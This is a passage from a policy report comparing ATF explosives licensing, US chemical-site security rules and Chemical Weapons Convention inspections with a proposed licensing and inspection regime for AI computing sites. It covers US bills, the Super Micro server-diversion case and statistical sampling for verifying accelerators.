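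Employers were no more diligent. They have 30 days to report a new employee who will handle explosives, but the inspector general estimated that fewer than 8% of 9,510 licensees had reported any new hires between May 2003 and January 2005. The estimate is based on how many amended clearance notices ATF sent out, so ATF's backlog could explain some of the shortfall. However, ATF's examiners confirmed that companies were not sending in updated staff lists. Of the 50 licensees with the most employees who handle explosives, 24 had reported no new ones, although they employed 13,380 such workers between them.

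By 2013, an investigator on a routine visit had to verify that every responsible person and possessor had passed a background check. But missing forms for current employees were still among the most common application errors ATF listed in 2024.

A company that has applied to renew its licence may keep buying explosives for up to 45 days after the old one expires. The 2013 review found that sellers could not reliably tell such a company from one whose licence had lapsed, because ATF issued letters confirming a pending renewal only to those who asked. A lapsed licensee could therefore have bought explosives, though this finding does not show that any did.

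ATF also used telephone interviews to vet people who said they used only explosive pest control devices, which farmers set off to scare birds and other animals. The inspector general found that investigators did not always verify this claim. ATF had no authority to issue a permit valid only for such devices, so someone who passed the interview could then buy other explosives.

A compute regulator could close some of these gaps more easily than ATF. A key opens an explosives magazine whether or not the FBI has finished checking the person who holds it. But people use a cluster of accelerators through accounts, and the law could require the operator to keep each account locked until the regulator clears its holder. Sellers and cloud companies could look up a licence in an online register that showed whether a renewal was pending. The administrators who control the accounts could still override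 the lock, so the regulator would have to vet them first.

### Who would apply for the example site

ATF's definition of a responsible person depends on who directs policy on the dangerous goods. At the example site, the investment fund, the building's operator, the cloud company and the AI developer may each direct part of that policy. The fund can sell the chips. The operator can cut the power and decides who enters the building. The cloud company opens and closes customers' accounts, and the developer chooses what to compute.

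An AI computing site may involve four firms, including a fund, a cloud company and a developer. If only the fund needed a licence, officials would be vetting the people who know least about how the site is used. Under explosives law, the manufacturer, the dealer and the blasting company each need their own licence, and following that model would mean four applications for one site. A lighter arrangement would make the cloud company the main licensee, because it controls access, and require it to name the responsible persons at the other three firms. A developer that owned and ran the whole site would be the only applicant.

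The regulator would also need to know who ultimately owns the fund. The version of the FRONTIER Act that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026 offers a model. It would create a public register of large AI developers and make them disclose their ultimate owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

A staff technician who can remove a server from its rack has actual possession. A system administrator with full rights over the cluster has constructive possession, even from another continent. The developer's researchers are harder to classify because their access varies. One may be able to start a job on all 50,000 accelerators, which is far more computing power than a thief could carry away, while another can use only a few servers for testing. A sensible rule would cover anyone who can use more than a set share of the cluster or change other people's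 permissions.

ATF's definition of a possessor covers only the applicant's own employees. Applied to AI compute, it would miss contractors, on whom data centres rely heavily, and AI agents. An agent with permission to start large jobs has as much control over compute as a researcher, but it has no criminal record to check. The only workable approach would be to hold a named person responsible for each agent's permissions.

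If the four firms listed 400 people between them, a regulator that performed as badly as ATF did in 2005 would leave about 35 unchecked. But it would oversee far fewer sites than ATF does, so it could check everyone again at each renewal.

The 90-day limit matters more for chips than for dynamite. If 50,000 accelerators stood idle for 90 days, the owner would lose 108 million chip-hours, enough for about 15 training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, those hours would be worth $216 million. The owner could avoid most of this loss by applying while the building was under construction, if the regulator would review the plans and the people first and visit once the servers were in place.

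### What a refusal would rest on

ATF's seven categories would not help much in deciding who should run a data centre. A felony conviction for fraud or computer crime might be relevant, but a dishonourable discharge has little bearing on the decision, and a ban on most foreign nationals would exclude a large share of AI researchers. There is also no official record of people who have trained dangerous models.

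Grounds for refusal that concern the company would be more useful. ATF can also refuse an applicant who fails to comply with state or local law, has violated the Safe Explosives Act or has falsified the application. The equivalents for compute could include a false statement about ownership, a past breach of export controls, an ultimate parent company in a country under a US arms embargo, or security too weak to stop someone from stealing a model. Officials could check all of these from documents or on a visit.

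But none of these grounds would stop a competent, law-abiding developer from training a model that turned out to be dangerous, and that risk is the main reason for proposing compute licences. To refuse such a developer, officials would have to assess its plans for the model as well as its record. ATF makes no similar assessment when it vets a quarry, because the effects of dynamite are already known.

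### The bills before Congress

Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 focus on AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. By their account, only the MONITOR Act would license models, and none would license compute.

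| Proposal | Licence for models | Who would test them | Power to block a model | Licence for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes, before release | Independent verification organisations | Yes | No |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | No general licence, but models must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes | No, but the regulator could limit "inputs" to development |
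| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No | Independent verification organisations | Yes | No |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would most directly affect a developer at the example site, who would need approval before releasing the finished model. The fund, the operator and the cloud company would not need approval. Approval would come after training, when the model already existed and someone could steal it.

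The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating compute. Government evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. The regulator could also limit developers' "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious input, so officials could in effect cap the size of a training run. But the limit would apply to developers, so anyone could still buy 50,000 accelerators and rent them out without permission. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) includes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most other measures would take 18 months, which they consider far too long.

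The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under its July version, the government would license independent assessors rather than developers. The assessors would judge whether each very large developer had an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk (King, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). That version counted a risk as catastrophic only if it involved death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill.

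An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, uses its compute threshold only to decide which developers must submit models to the Department of Energy for testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill does not require permission to own compute.

### Entrenching large firms

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Critics suspected that OpenAI, a market leader, wanted to keep out its rivals. That would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator to its own advantage. Licensing can entrench large firms because legal advice and security audits cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, and because established companies can help write standards that they already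 meet.

Explosives licensing suggests that the first problem is avoidable. ATF's licensees range from manufacturers to farmers who scare birds, because the fee is low and the checks are the same for everyone. A compute licence would be more expensive because it would have to cover serious security, and the usual reply is to set a high threshold. Suppose an application costs $1 million and each accelerator costs $30,000. The application would add less than 0.1% to the $1.5 billion cost of the example site's chips. It would add more than 4% for a company with 760 accelerators, just enough to reach the 12,000,000 TPP export threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act similarly imposed heavier duties on larger developers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

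A high threshold does not affect who writes the standards. Companies can also use their influence to weaken a law, which may be the greater danger at present. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it read as a victory for the company's business interests. A month earlier Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had urged the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards and to require independent audits. These measures would help, but officials would still depend on the industry for much of their technical knowledge.

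### Power in the hands of the licensor

Licensing also gives power to whoever issues the licences. ATF decides on applications from thousands of businesses that most politicians have never heard of. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts roughly five frontier AI companies. A government that could refuse one of them a licence could reward a friendly company or punish a critical one, and might get its way just by hinting at a delay.

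Supporters of licensing reply that the law can limit this discretion through fixed criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing a model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included such a procedure for emergency orders. A developer could seek a rapid hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary had to justify the order, and then go to a federal court. Congress would receive a copy of every order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

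Explosives licensing has all three safeguards, but its record on deadlines is mixed. People in the barred categories can ask ATF for an individual exemption. A draft ATF order set a target of 74 days for these decisions, but the inspector general found in 2005 that they took more than 121 days on average. In 13 cases, field offices took over six months to process requests that ATF eventually granted. The law should therefore specify what happens when a deadline passes. Automatic approval would let applicants through unchecked when an office is understaffed, while automatic refusal would let officials block a company by doing nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that the pre-release checks OpenAI has proposed would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to carry them out.

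Appeals protect AI companies less than they protect quarries, because a developer that wins in court after a year may already have lost its place in the market. Fixed criteria protect applicants better, and they are easier to apply to a compute licence than to a model licence. Officials can establish who owns a data centre and how well it is guarded, but experts may disagree about whether a new model is dangerous. The government would still have discretion without a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising the way the Trump administration already approves models, and a company rejected under an informal system has much less to appeal against.

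## Inspecting explosives stores and chemical plants

A background check covers an applicant only up to the day it is run. An official has to visit to find out whether a quarry still locks its explosives magazine two years later, or whether a dye factory makes only dyes. ATF investigators count the explosives that a licensee may lawfully own and check how the licensee stores them, while OPCW inspectors mostly try to confirm that a plant is not making something forbidden.

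### A visit to a magazine

The Safe Explosives Act requires ATF to inspect every licensee's magazines at least once every three years. ATF's policy is to inspect in the 12 months before a licence expires, so that the result is available when the company applies to renew. The investigator checks the company's file for past violations, then goes to the site, interviews the responsible persons and examines the business records.

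Federal rules recognise five types of explosives magazine, some of them permanent buildings and others mobile. One type, the day-box, is a portable chest that nobody may leave unattended with explosives inside. The investigator compares the walls, doors and locks with the exact standards for each type. For example, a steel hood must cover the padlock so that a thief cannot saw through the lock. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General describes a violation in which the hood was 3/16 of an inch thick instead of 1/4.

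The tables of distances set the minimum gap between a magazine and the nearest road, railway, building or other magazine. The gap depends on the type and weight of the explosives, so a quarry that doubles its stock may have to store some of it farther away. A change nearby can also make a lawful magazine unlawful. An investigator who covers gas drilling told the inspector general's staff that inspections there include checking how close the drill paths run to the magazines.

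The investigator then counts the explosives and compares the total with the licensee's records. The licensee must keep a daily summary of how much went into each magazine, came out and remained, and must complete it by the next business day. If a magazine held 400 sticks of dynamite on Monday evening and the licensee recorded the removal of 60 on Tuesday, the investigator should find 340 on Wednesday morning. If there are only 330, the records are wrong or someone has taken ten sticks. The comparison is less reliable for bulk explosives, which are emulsions and slurries, because they settle and their volume changes with temperature and humidity. A small shortfall may therefore not indicate theft or a recording error.

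The visit ends with a meeting at which the investigator goes through the violations and tells the licensee how to correct them. ATF does not close the inspection until the licensee has corrected them. Its follow-up used to be weaker. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed in the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms* (2000) found no evidence that licensees had corrected 75 of the 311 violations its auditors checked at three offices. Inspectors said they often relied on the next year's visit to see whether a company had fixed a problem, but the reports from those visits seldom mentioned it.

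Serious penalties are rare. Between fiscal years 2006 and 2011, half of the inspections that found violations led only to a written list of them. About 25% led to a warning letter, 10% to a formal meeting with a supervisor and 3% to an attempt to revoke the licence.

### How well ATF kept up

In a 2013 review, the inspector general found that ATF had carried out at least 17,719 of the 18,917 inspections the law required over six years, or about 94%. In fiscal year 2011 it did about 3,400, or between five and six per investigator, in addition to visits to new applicants and gun dealers.

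Record-keeping problems may explain most of the remaining 6%. In 744 cases ATF appeared to have finished the inspection after the licence expired, but it had not always recorded the date of the visit. In another 454 cases the reviewers could find no inspection that met the legal standard. ATF kept licences and inspections in separate databases that did not share data. A company that moved or changed its legal form received a new licence number, so its old inspection no longer matched its new licence. When the reviewers asked ATF to look into 95 licensees with no apparent inspection, staff searched by hand and found that 36 had received one under a different number. The other 59 seemed to have gone out of business before an inspection was due. Nineteen of the 25 field divisions kept their own lists to track the work.

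ATF could not use the same databases to count explosives magazines. In 2005 it had put the number belonging to licensees at 22,791, but by 2013 its employees said they did not know the exact figure. Investigators created a new entry for a magazine at every visit, and nobody could reliably remove the duplicates. After a flood, ATF could not have used the system to find out how many magazines were under water. The inspector general recommended giving each company a permanent identifying number. A register of AI chips and their owners would need such numbers from the start.

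Violations fell from an average of 0.58 per inspection to 0.32 during the period. This might mean that licensees had improved, or that investigators had become more lenient. The inspector general did not assess the content of the inspections, and only five field divisions regularly rechecked a random sample that included visits where the investigator had found nothing wrong. The most common violation throughout was an inaccurate daily summary, which accounted for 23% of the total.

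Extra inspections made little apparent difference. The reviewers followed 117 licensees whom ATF had marked for an additional "recall" inspection after finding violations. Of the 92 who received one, 80% had improved by the next regular inspection, compared with 84% of the 25 who did not. The groups were small and ATF had not chosen at random which licensees to reinspect, so recall inspections may still help some of them, but ATF had no analysis showing which ones.

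Companies that closed were harder to control. They must hand their records to a successor or to ATF, which may need them to trace stolen explosives, but fewer than half of those that closed between 2006 and 2011 did so. ATF usually threatens to revoke the licence, which a closed company no longer needs. Gun dealers who withhold such records can go to prison for up to five years, but explosives dealers faced no comparable penalty.

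ATF accepted five of the seven recommendations at least in part. According to a summary by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, ATF rejected the proposals to analyse its inspection data more thoroughly and to stop telephone inspections of users of explosive pest control devices.

### Stores outside the system

ATF's power to inspect depends on the licence, which state and local government bodies do not need. They must follow the federal storage rules, but ATF can visit only if they invite it or share a magazine with ATF. Federal agencies and the armed forces are exempt from both the licence requirement and the storage rules.

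In July 2004 thieves took several hundred pounds of explosives from police magazines at a city and county site in California. Police caught them and recovered the explosives, but members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to look into government explosives stores. GAO staff visited 18 stores in four states, belonging to 13 police bomb squads and a public university. The stores did not need a federal licence or inspection, and most did not need either from state or local regulators, according to GAO's *ATF* (2005). The staff saw locked gates, fences and patrols. Four stores had electronic security, and one of those systems was out of order. The possible breaches of federal rules mainly concerned safety rather than security.

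This evidence does not show that exempt stores were worse than licensed ones. Government stores accounted for nine of the 205 thefts and losses reported nationwide in about three years, although GAO found one more that was missing from ATF's database. ATF had inspected 77 government stores by invitation since January 2002 and found no systemic violations, but an agency with a neglected store is less likely to invite an inspector. ATF did not know how many government stores there were, so it could not judge their general condition. A compute law that exempted government supercomputers would leave a similar gap in the regulator's knowledge.

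### Two ammonium nitrate disasters

ATF's licensing does not cover plain ammonium nitrate fertiliser, so its investigators had no reason to count the stock at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas. On 17 April 2013 a fire at the company's warehouse set off about 30 tons of the fertiliser. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The company had kept the fertiliser in wooden bins in a wooden building without sprinklers. It had told a Texas state agency that it held up to 270 tons, but it had not told the Department of Homeland Security, which ran a security programme for chemical sites and had never inspected the plant.

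The explosion in Beirut on 4 August 2020 was far larger. In 2014 the Lebanese authorities had moved 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate from an impounded ship to a hangar at the port. Customs officials repeatedly wrote to the courts for permission to sell or export it, and security officials warned the country's leaders two weeks before the disaster, but nobody removed it. When a fire reached the hangar, the ammonium nitrate exploded, killing more than 200 people and wrecking whole districts of the city.

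In Texas, one agency knew how much ammonium nitrate was stored, but a different agency had the power to inspect the plant. In Beirut, many officials already knew what was in the hangar and would have learned little from more inspections. No one there had both the authority and the duty to move the fertiliser by a fixed date.

The federal rule on ammonium nitrate sales, still unfinished, is meant to stop bombers from buying the fertiliser. Under it, the Department of Homeland Security would register buyers and sellers and check them against the government's terrorist watchlist. Neither explosion began with a sale to a bomber, though registration might still have brought the West plant to the department's attention. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, quotes the department's budget summary for fiscal year 2026, which cites the rule's delay and the end of the programme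 that should have covered West as the two reasons to cut $40 million and 178 posts from chemical security.

### The chemical-site programme that expired

From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required companies to report listed chemicals they held above certain quantities or concentrations. Officials then decided which sites would be most dangerous if terrorists attacked or robbed them. By 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had classed about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each of these wrote a security plan to meet 18 standards, on subjects such as fences, access, computer security and staff checks. Inspectors were supposed to return every two years to check that the site was following its plan, and CISA could order it to correct any failings.

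The programme rested on a temporary law, which Congress allowed to expire on 28 July 2023. Murray, CISA's associate director for chemical security, wrote four months later in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory programme for chemical security for the first time in 15 years. It still had none in September 2026, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*. Owners of high-risk sites now decide for themselves how much security they need. CISA can no longer require them to report their chemicals, so it cannot keep its list of high-risk sites up to date.

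CISA's voluntary ChemLock programme offers advice and site assessments, but the agency has stopped most of the assessments. The number of chemical security staff in its two main divisions fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. Companies told GAO they no longer knew whom to call. If Congress revived the programme, CISA would first have to rebuild much of its expertise.

Nobody has measured how the lapse has affected security. CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effects, and GAO could not use the old inspection records because CISA no longer maintains them reliably. The only evidence is testimony from officials and companies, who agreed that the worst loss was the check of staff and visitors against the terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot consult themselves. When the programme ended, CISA was continuously vetting about 500,000 people at a cost of roughly $500,000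 a year. The department says the checks had identified 13 people on the watchlist. Over about eight years, that comes to some $300,000 per match, and whether it was good value depends on whether any of the 13 was planning an attack. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but the department rejected it.

ATF inspects explosives stores under a permanent law that Congress does not have to renew every few years. An expiry date on a compute licensing law would force Congress to reconsider outdated thresholds, but the program could lose its whole inspection staff each time the law came up for renewal. Congress could avoid this risk by putting the expiry date on the thresholds alone.

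### Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

International inspections begin with reports that companies submit to their national authority, which passes the information to the OPCW. Britain's authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, and the law requires them to supply the information and let inspectors in. India's national authority (NACWC) tells companies that refusing, delaying or obstructing an inspection is an offence.

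States must report each year's activities by 31 March of the following year. They must also send plans for the coming year, at least 90 days before it starts for Schedule 1 facilities and at least 60 days before for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 101 states that had reported on 2024 by the end of March 2026. Of these, 76 had met the 31 March 2025 deadline and 25 were late, including Belgium by one day and Kuwait by almost a year.

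The declarations also allow a simple cross-check, since the exporting and importing states should both report the same shipment. For 2023, states declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals large enough to compare, and the two sides' figures disagreed in 567 (70%) of them (OPCW, 2025). Differences in rounding, dates or customs codes can cause a mismatch, so this is not evidence of mass smuggling. But so many mismatches make a missing shipment hard to spot among the clerical errors.

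### Choosing which plants to visit

The OPCW inspects Schedule 2 sites according to the risk each one poses. It selects Schedule 3 sites and plants making unscheduled organic chemicals largely at random, with some adjustments. For example, a mixed site is less likely to be selected if the OPCW has already inspected it under another category. The table gives the position at the end of 2024.

| Type of site | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share of inspectable sites |
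|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% |

At this pace, the OPCW would need 32 years to visit every inspectable plant in the unscheduled category once. If it picked plants at random, each would have about a 27% chance of at least one visit in ten years.

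The convention also limits how often a country must receive inspectors. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants combined, the annual maximum is three inspections plus 5% of the declared sites, up to a cap of 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 can receive at most 20. The limit protects governments from a heavy burden, but it makes sites in countries with the largest chemical industries the least likely to be inspected.

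The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 200 by 2024. In its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), delivered in March, the UK government called for a return to the pre-pandemic level.

### What happens at the plant

The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice before its team arrives at a Schedule 2 site, and 120 hours' notice for a Schedule 3 or unscheduled site. Inspections may last up to 96 hours at Schedule 2 sites and 24 hours at the others, unless both sides agree to an extension. In 2024, inspections took an average of about 18 inspector-days at Schedule 2 sites and about eight at unscheduled sites.

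At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors check that the plant's production and consumption match its declaration, that nobody has diverted the listed chemicals to a forbidden purpose, and that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. They can follow the material from the delivery bay through storage tanks, pipes and reactors to the waste treatment area, and compare what they see with the records. At the other plants, they mainly check the declaration and the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals, and they have more limited rights to see records.

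Inspectors may ask for samples, which the plant's own staff normally take while the inspectors watch. Only six of the 200 inspections in 2024 involved sampling and analysis, down from 11 of 241 in 2015. In the rest, inspectors based their conclusions on equipment, documents and conversation. Such evidence may be enough at a plant whose equipment plainly could not handle a nerve agent safely, but it is weaker at a plant that switches between products.

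In 2024, inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for compliance questions they could not settle. They raised issues needing further attention in 11 inspections and recommended adding information to the declaration in 108. Because of errors in declarations, three teams went to plants that were not subject to inspection.

Routine inspections mostly correct paperwork. Sceptics could be right that only honest plants appear on the list of declared sites, and supporters could also be right that inspections make it more expensive to produce weapons. A government planning to make them cannot easily use a large declared plant, since inspectors might arrive with two to five days' warning, so it must build a secret one. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes the inspections modestly, as a confidence-building measure.

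### Managed access

A company may fear that inspectors will learn the recipe for a profitable drug, and such fears have kept inspection regimes from starting. Wasil and colleagues recount that the US rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information.

The chemical convention deals with the problem through managed access, which lets a site protect its secrets as long as inspectors can still find out what they came to check. It describes the measures most fully for challenge inspections, during which staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. They may ask inspectors to pick some of the rooms at random instead of entering all of them. They may also restrict the analysis of a sample to whether it contains scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products. In return, the state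 must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons.

Suppose a drug company has covered a control panel that shows the temperatures of a secret process. The inspectors only need to know whether the reactor behind the panel is producing a Schedule 1 chemical, so the company can offer a sample from the reactor's outlet instead of uncovering the panel. The OPCW's instruments can run in a mode that reports only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so the inspectors don't learn what the drug is.

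Managed access works because inspectors have a narrow question to answer and a forbidden chemical leaves a physical trace. It works less well when more of the site is hidden, since inspectors who find nothing in three rooms learn little about a fourth. Anyone who wants to use managed access for AI data centres will need an equally narrow question.

### Challenge inspections

A routine inspection covers only a site that a state has declared. The convention also provides challenge inspections for suspicions about other places. One member state can ask the OPCW to inspect any location in another, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state may receive as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. Once the team arrives, the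 state has up to 108 hours to let the inspectors inside the site's perimeter, but they can watch departing vehicles while they wait.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW recorded no request in 2024, although it continued to train for these inspections. Governments have reasons not to request one. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence, and the accused may retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence has gone, the accused state can claim that the OPCW has cleared it.

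The OPCW cannot fill the gap by itself. In March 2026 its head told member states that allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war were of serious concern, but that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). A domestic regulator such as ATF is better placed because it can inspect a licensee without an accusation from another company.

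### Safety, quantity and absence

Safety is the easiest thing for an inspector to check. Confirming the thickness of a steel hood or the distance to a road takes only a tape measure, and these measurements usually stay the same until somebody builds or moves something. Security plans of the kind CFATS required are nearly as easy to check, although an alarm that works on the day of the visit may fail the next week. Neither check shows what the owner intends to do with the goods.

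Quantities are harder to verify, because a count shows only what was in stock on the day of the inspection. A theft soon after an ATF visit could go undetected for three years unless the licensee noticed and reported it. A count also covers only what is still in the magazine. If the records show that a crew took out 60 sticks for a blast, the investigator can check the entry but cannot confirm that the crew used them all, because exploded sticks can't be counted. The OPCW has the same difficulty with a Schedule 2 chemical that a plant has consumed, though its inspectors can check whether the amount of finished product is plausible.

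The absence of forbidden production is the hardest thing for inspectors to establish. A team can conclude only that it saw no sign of a nerve agent in the places it visited, at the time. Even a positive finding may leave questions unresolved. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian research centre, and six years later the OPCW was still waiting for the information it needed to close the case.

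Finding nothing prohibited at declared sites also gives no evidence about undeclared ones. After Syria joined the convention in 2013, it amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and activities involving six chemical warfare agents. The OPCW has raised 26 issues about Syria's declarations since 2014 and had resolved seven of them by March 2026. Its inspectors could begin to search properly only after the government fell in December 2024. They now think more than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme, and they visited 20 of them in the year to March 2026.

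One visit shows how much the inspectors still depended on their hosts. In August 2025, experts from the former government told the OPCW that a military base near Aleppo held 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. The OPCW advised the new authorities to keep the cylinders where they were, and postponed its visit because the area was unsafe. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, and the next day said someone had taken them away on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. The inspectors went to the scrapyard and found pieces of metal that may have come from the cylinders.

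## Inspecting AI data centres

An inspector at the example site would need to find out whether 50,000 accelerators are in the building, whether they are the ones the owner declared, and what they are computing. Counting the servers helps show that the accelerators are there. The inspector would also have to test them to prove that they are genuine, and would need records to find out what they compute, because a rack of servers looks the same whether it is training a model or forecasting the weather. If US prosecutors are right about a case involving the server maker Super Micro Computer, inspectors have already reached a wrong conclusion by relying on a count.

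### The Super Micro case

Super Micro is a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia accelerators. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send its servers to China without the required US export licences. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

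According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian firm that the indictment calls Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The paperwork named Company-1 as the end user. Prosecutors say the real customers were in China, and servers worth at least $510 million went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At an assumed $300,000 per eight-accelerator server, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers, a third more than the example site has.

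Super Micro's compliance staff put some shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). A separate internal investigation in 2024 reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company knew of any diversion. Gerut notes in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026) that the alleged scheme was already under way at the time.

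In August 2025 the compliance staff audited the servers that Company-1 was supposed to be storing. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026), citing the indictment, reports that Sun texted Liaw afterwards that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* attributes the same count to the compliance team. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants presented non-working replicas in their place. In December 2025 the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases, and prosecutors say the defendants reused some of the replicas.

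The Justice Department describes the December episode only as an attempt to pass the inspection, but Super Micro's chief executive wrote in a letter that the scheme had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team (Supermicro, 2026).

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, and EconoTimes reported in December that he was due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers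 to China* (Constantin, 2026).

Super Micro itself is not a defendant. In August Supermicro (2026) announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the alleged scheme. The company dismissed some staff and adopted new compliance measures but did not describe them.

Counting the units and checking their labels shows only that objects with the right markings are in the room, not that they work, and a good replica would pass both checks. The units' location in a warehouse should also have raised questions. If each of the 2,107 units held eight accelerators, renting them out at $2 per chip-hour would have brought in about $800,000 a day. A buyer may have an innocent reason to store such equipment, such as a delay in getting a power connection, but an inspector should ask for proof.

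### Testing a random sample

Accelerators are easier to authenticate than most controlled goods because a replica cannot match the computing performance of a genuine one. The inspector picks a server, and the operator moves the server's work elsewhere. Each of its eight accelerators then runs a calculation whose answer the inspector already knows, and must return the right answer at the speed expected of its model.

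Another test can identify the individual chip. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture, as Ansari describes. The inspector could send the chip a random number, have the chip sign it with its key, and check the signature against the manufacturer's records. Nvidia designed this feature to reassure cloud customers, and it does not protect against an owner who physically attacks the chip, so the speed test is still worth doing.

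Testing all 6,250 servers would take too long, but a random sample can be surprisingly small. If a fraction f of the servers is missing or fake, each randomly chosen server passes with probability 1 − f. All n tests pass with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one problem is:

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

With f at 5% and 59 tests, the chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 95%. The table applies the formula to the example site.

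| Share missing or fake | Servers | Accelerators | Tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 625 | 5,000 | 29 |
| 5% | about 312 | 2,500 | 59 |
| 1.52% | 95 | 760 | 196 |
| 1% | about 62 | 500 | 299 |

The formula does not include the size of the site, so 59 tests would work about as well at a site ten times larger. Because inspectors would not test the same server twice, they would need slightly fewer tests, about 290 for a 1% loss. Small thefts are much harder to find. If a single server were missing, 299 tests would have less than a 5% chance of revealing it.

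The regulator must therefore decide what size of loss matters. If the licence threshold were 760 H100s, the figure worked out earlier from the US export rule, it would make sense to look for losses of that size, which takes 196 tests. A clean result would mean that a loss of 760 or more accelerators, taken as whole servers, would probably have been detected, but it would not prove that every server was present.

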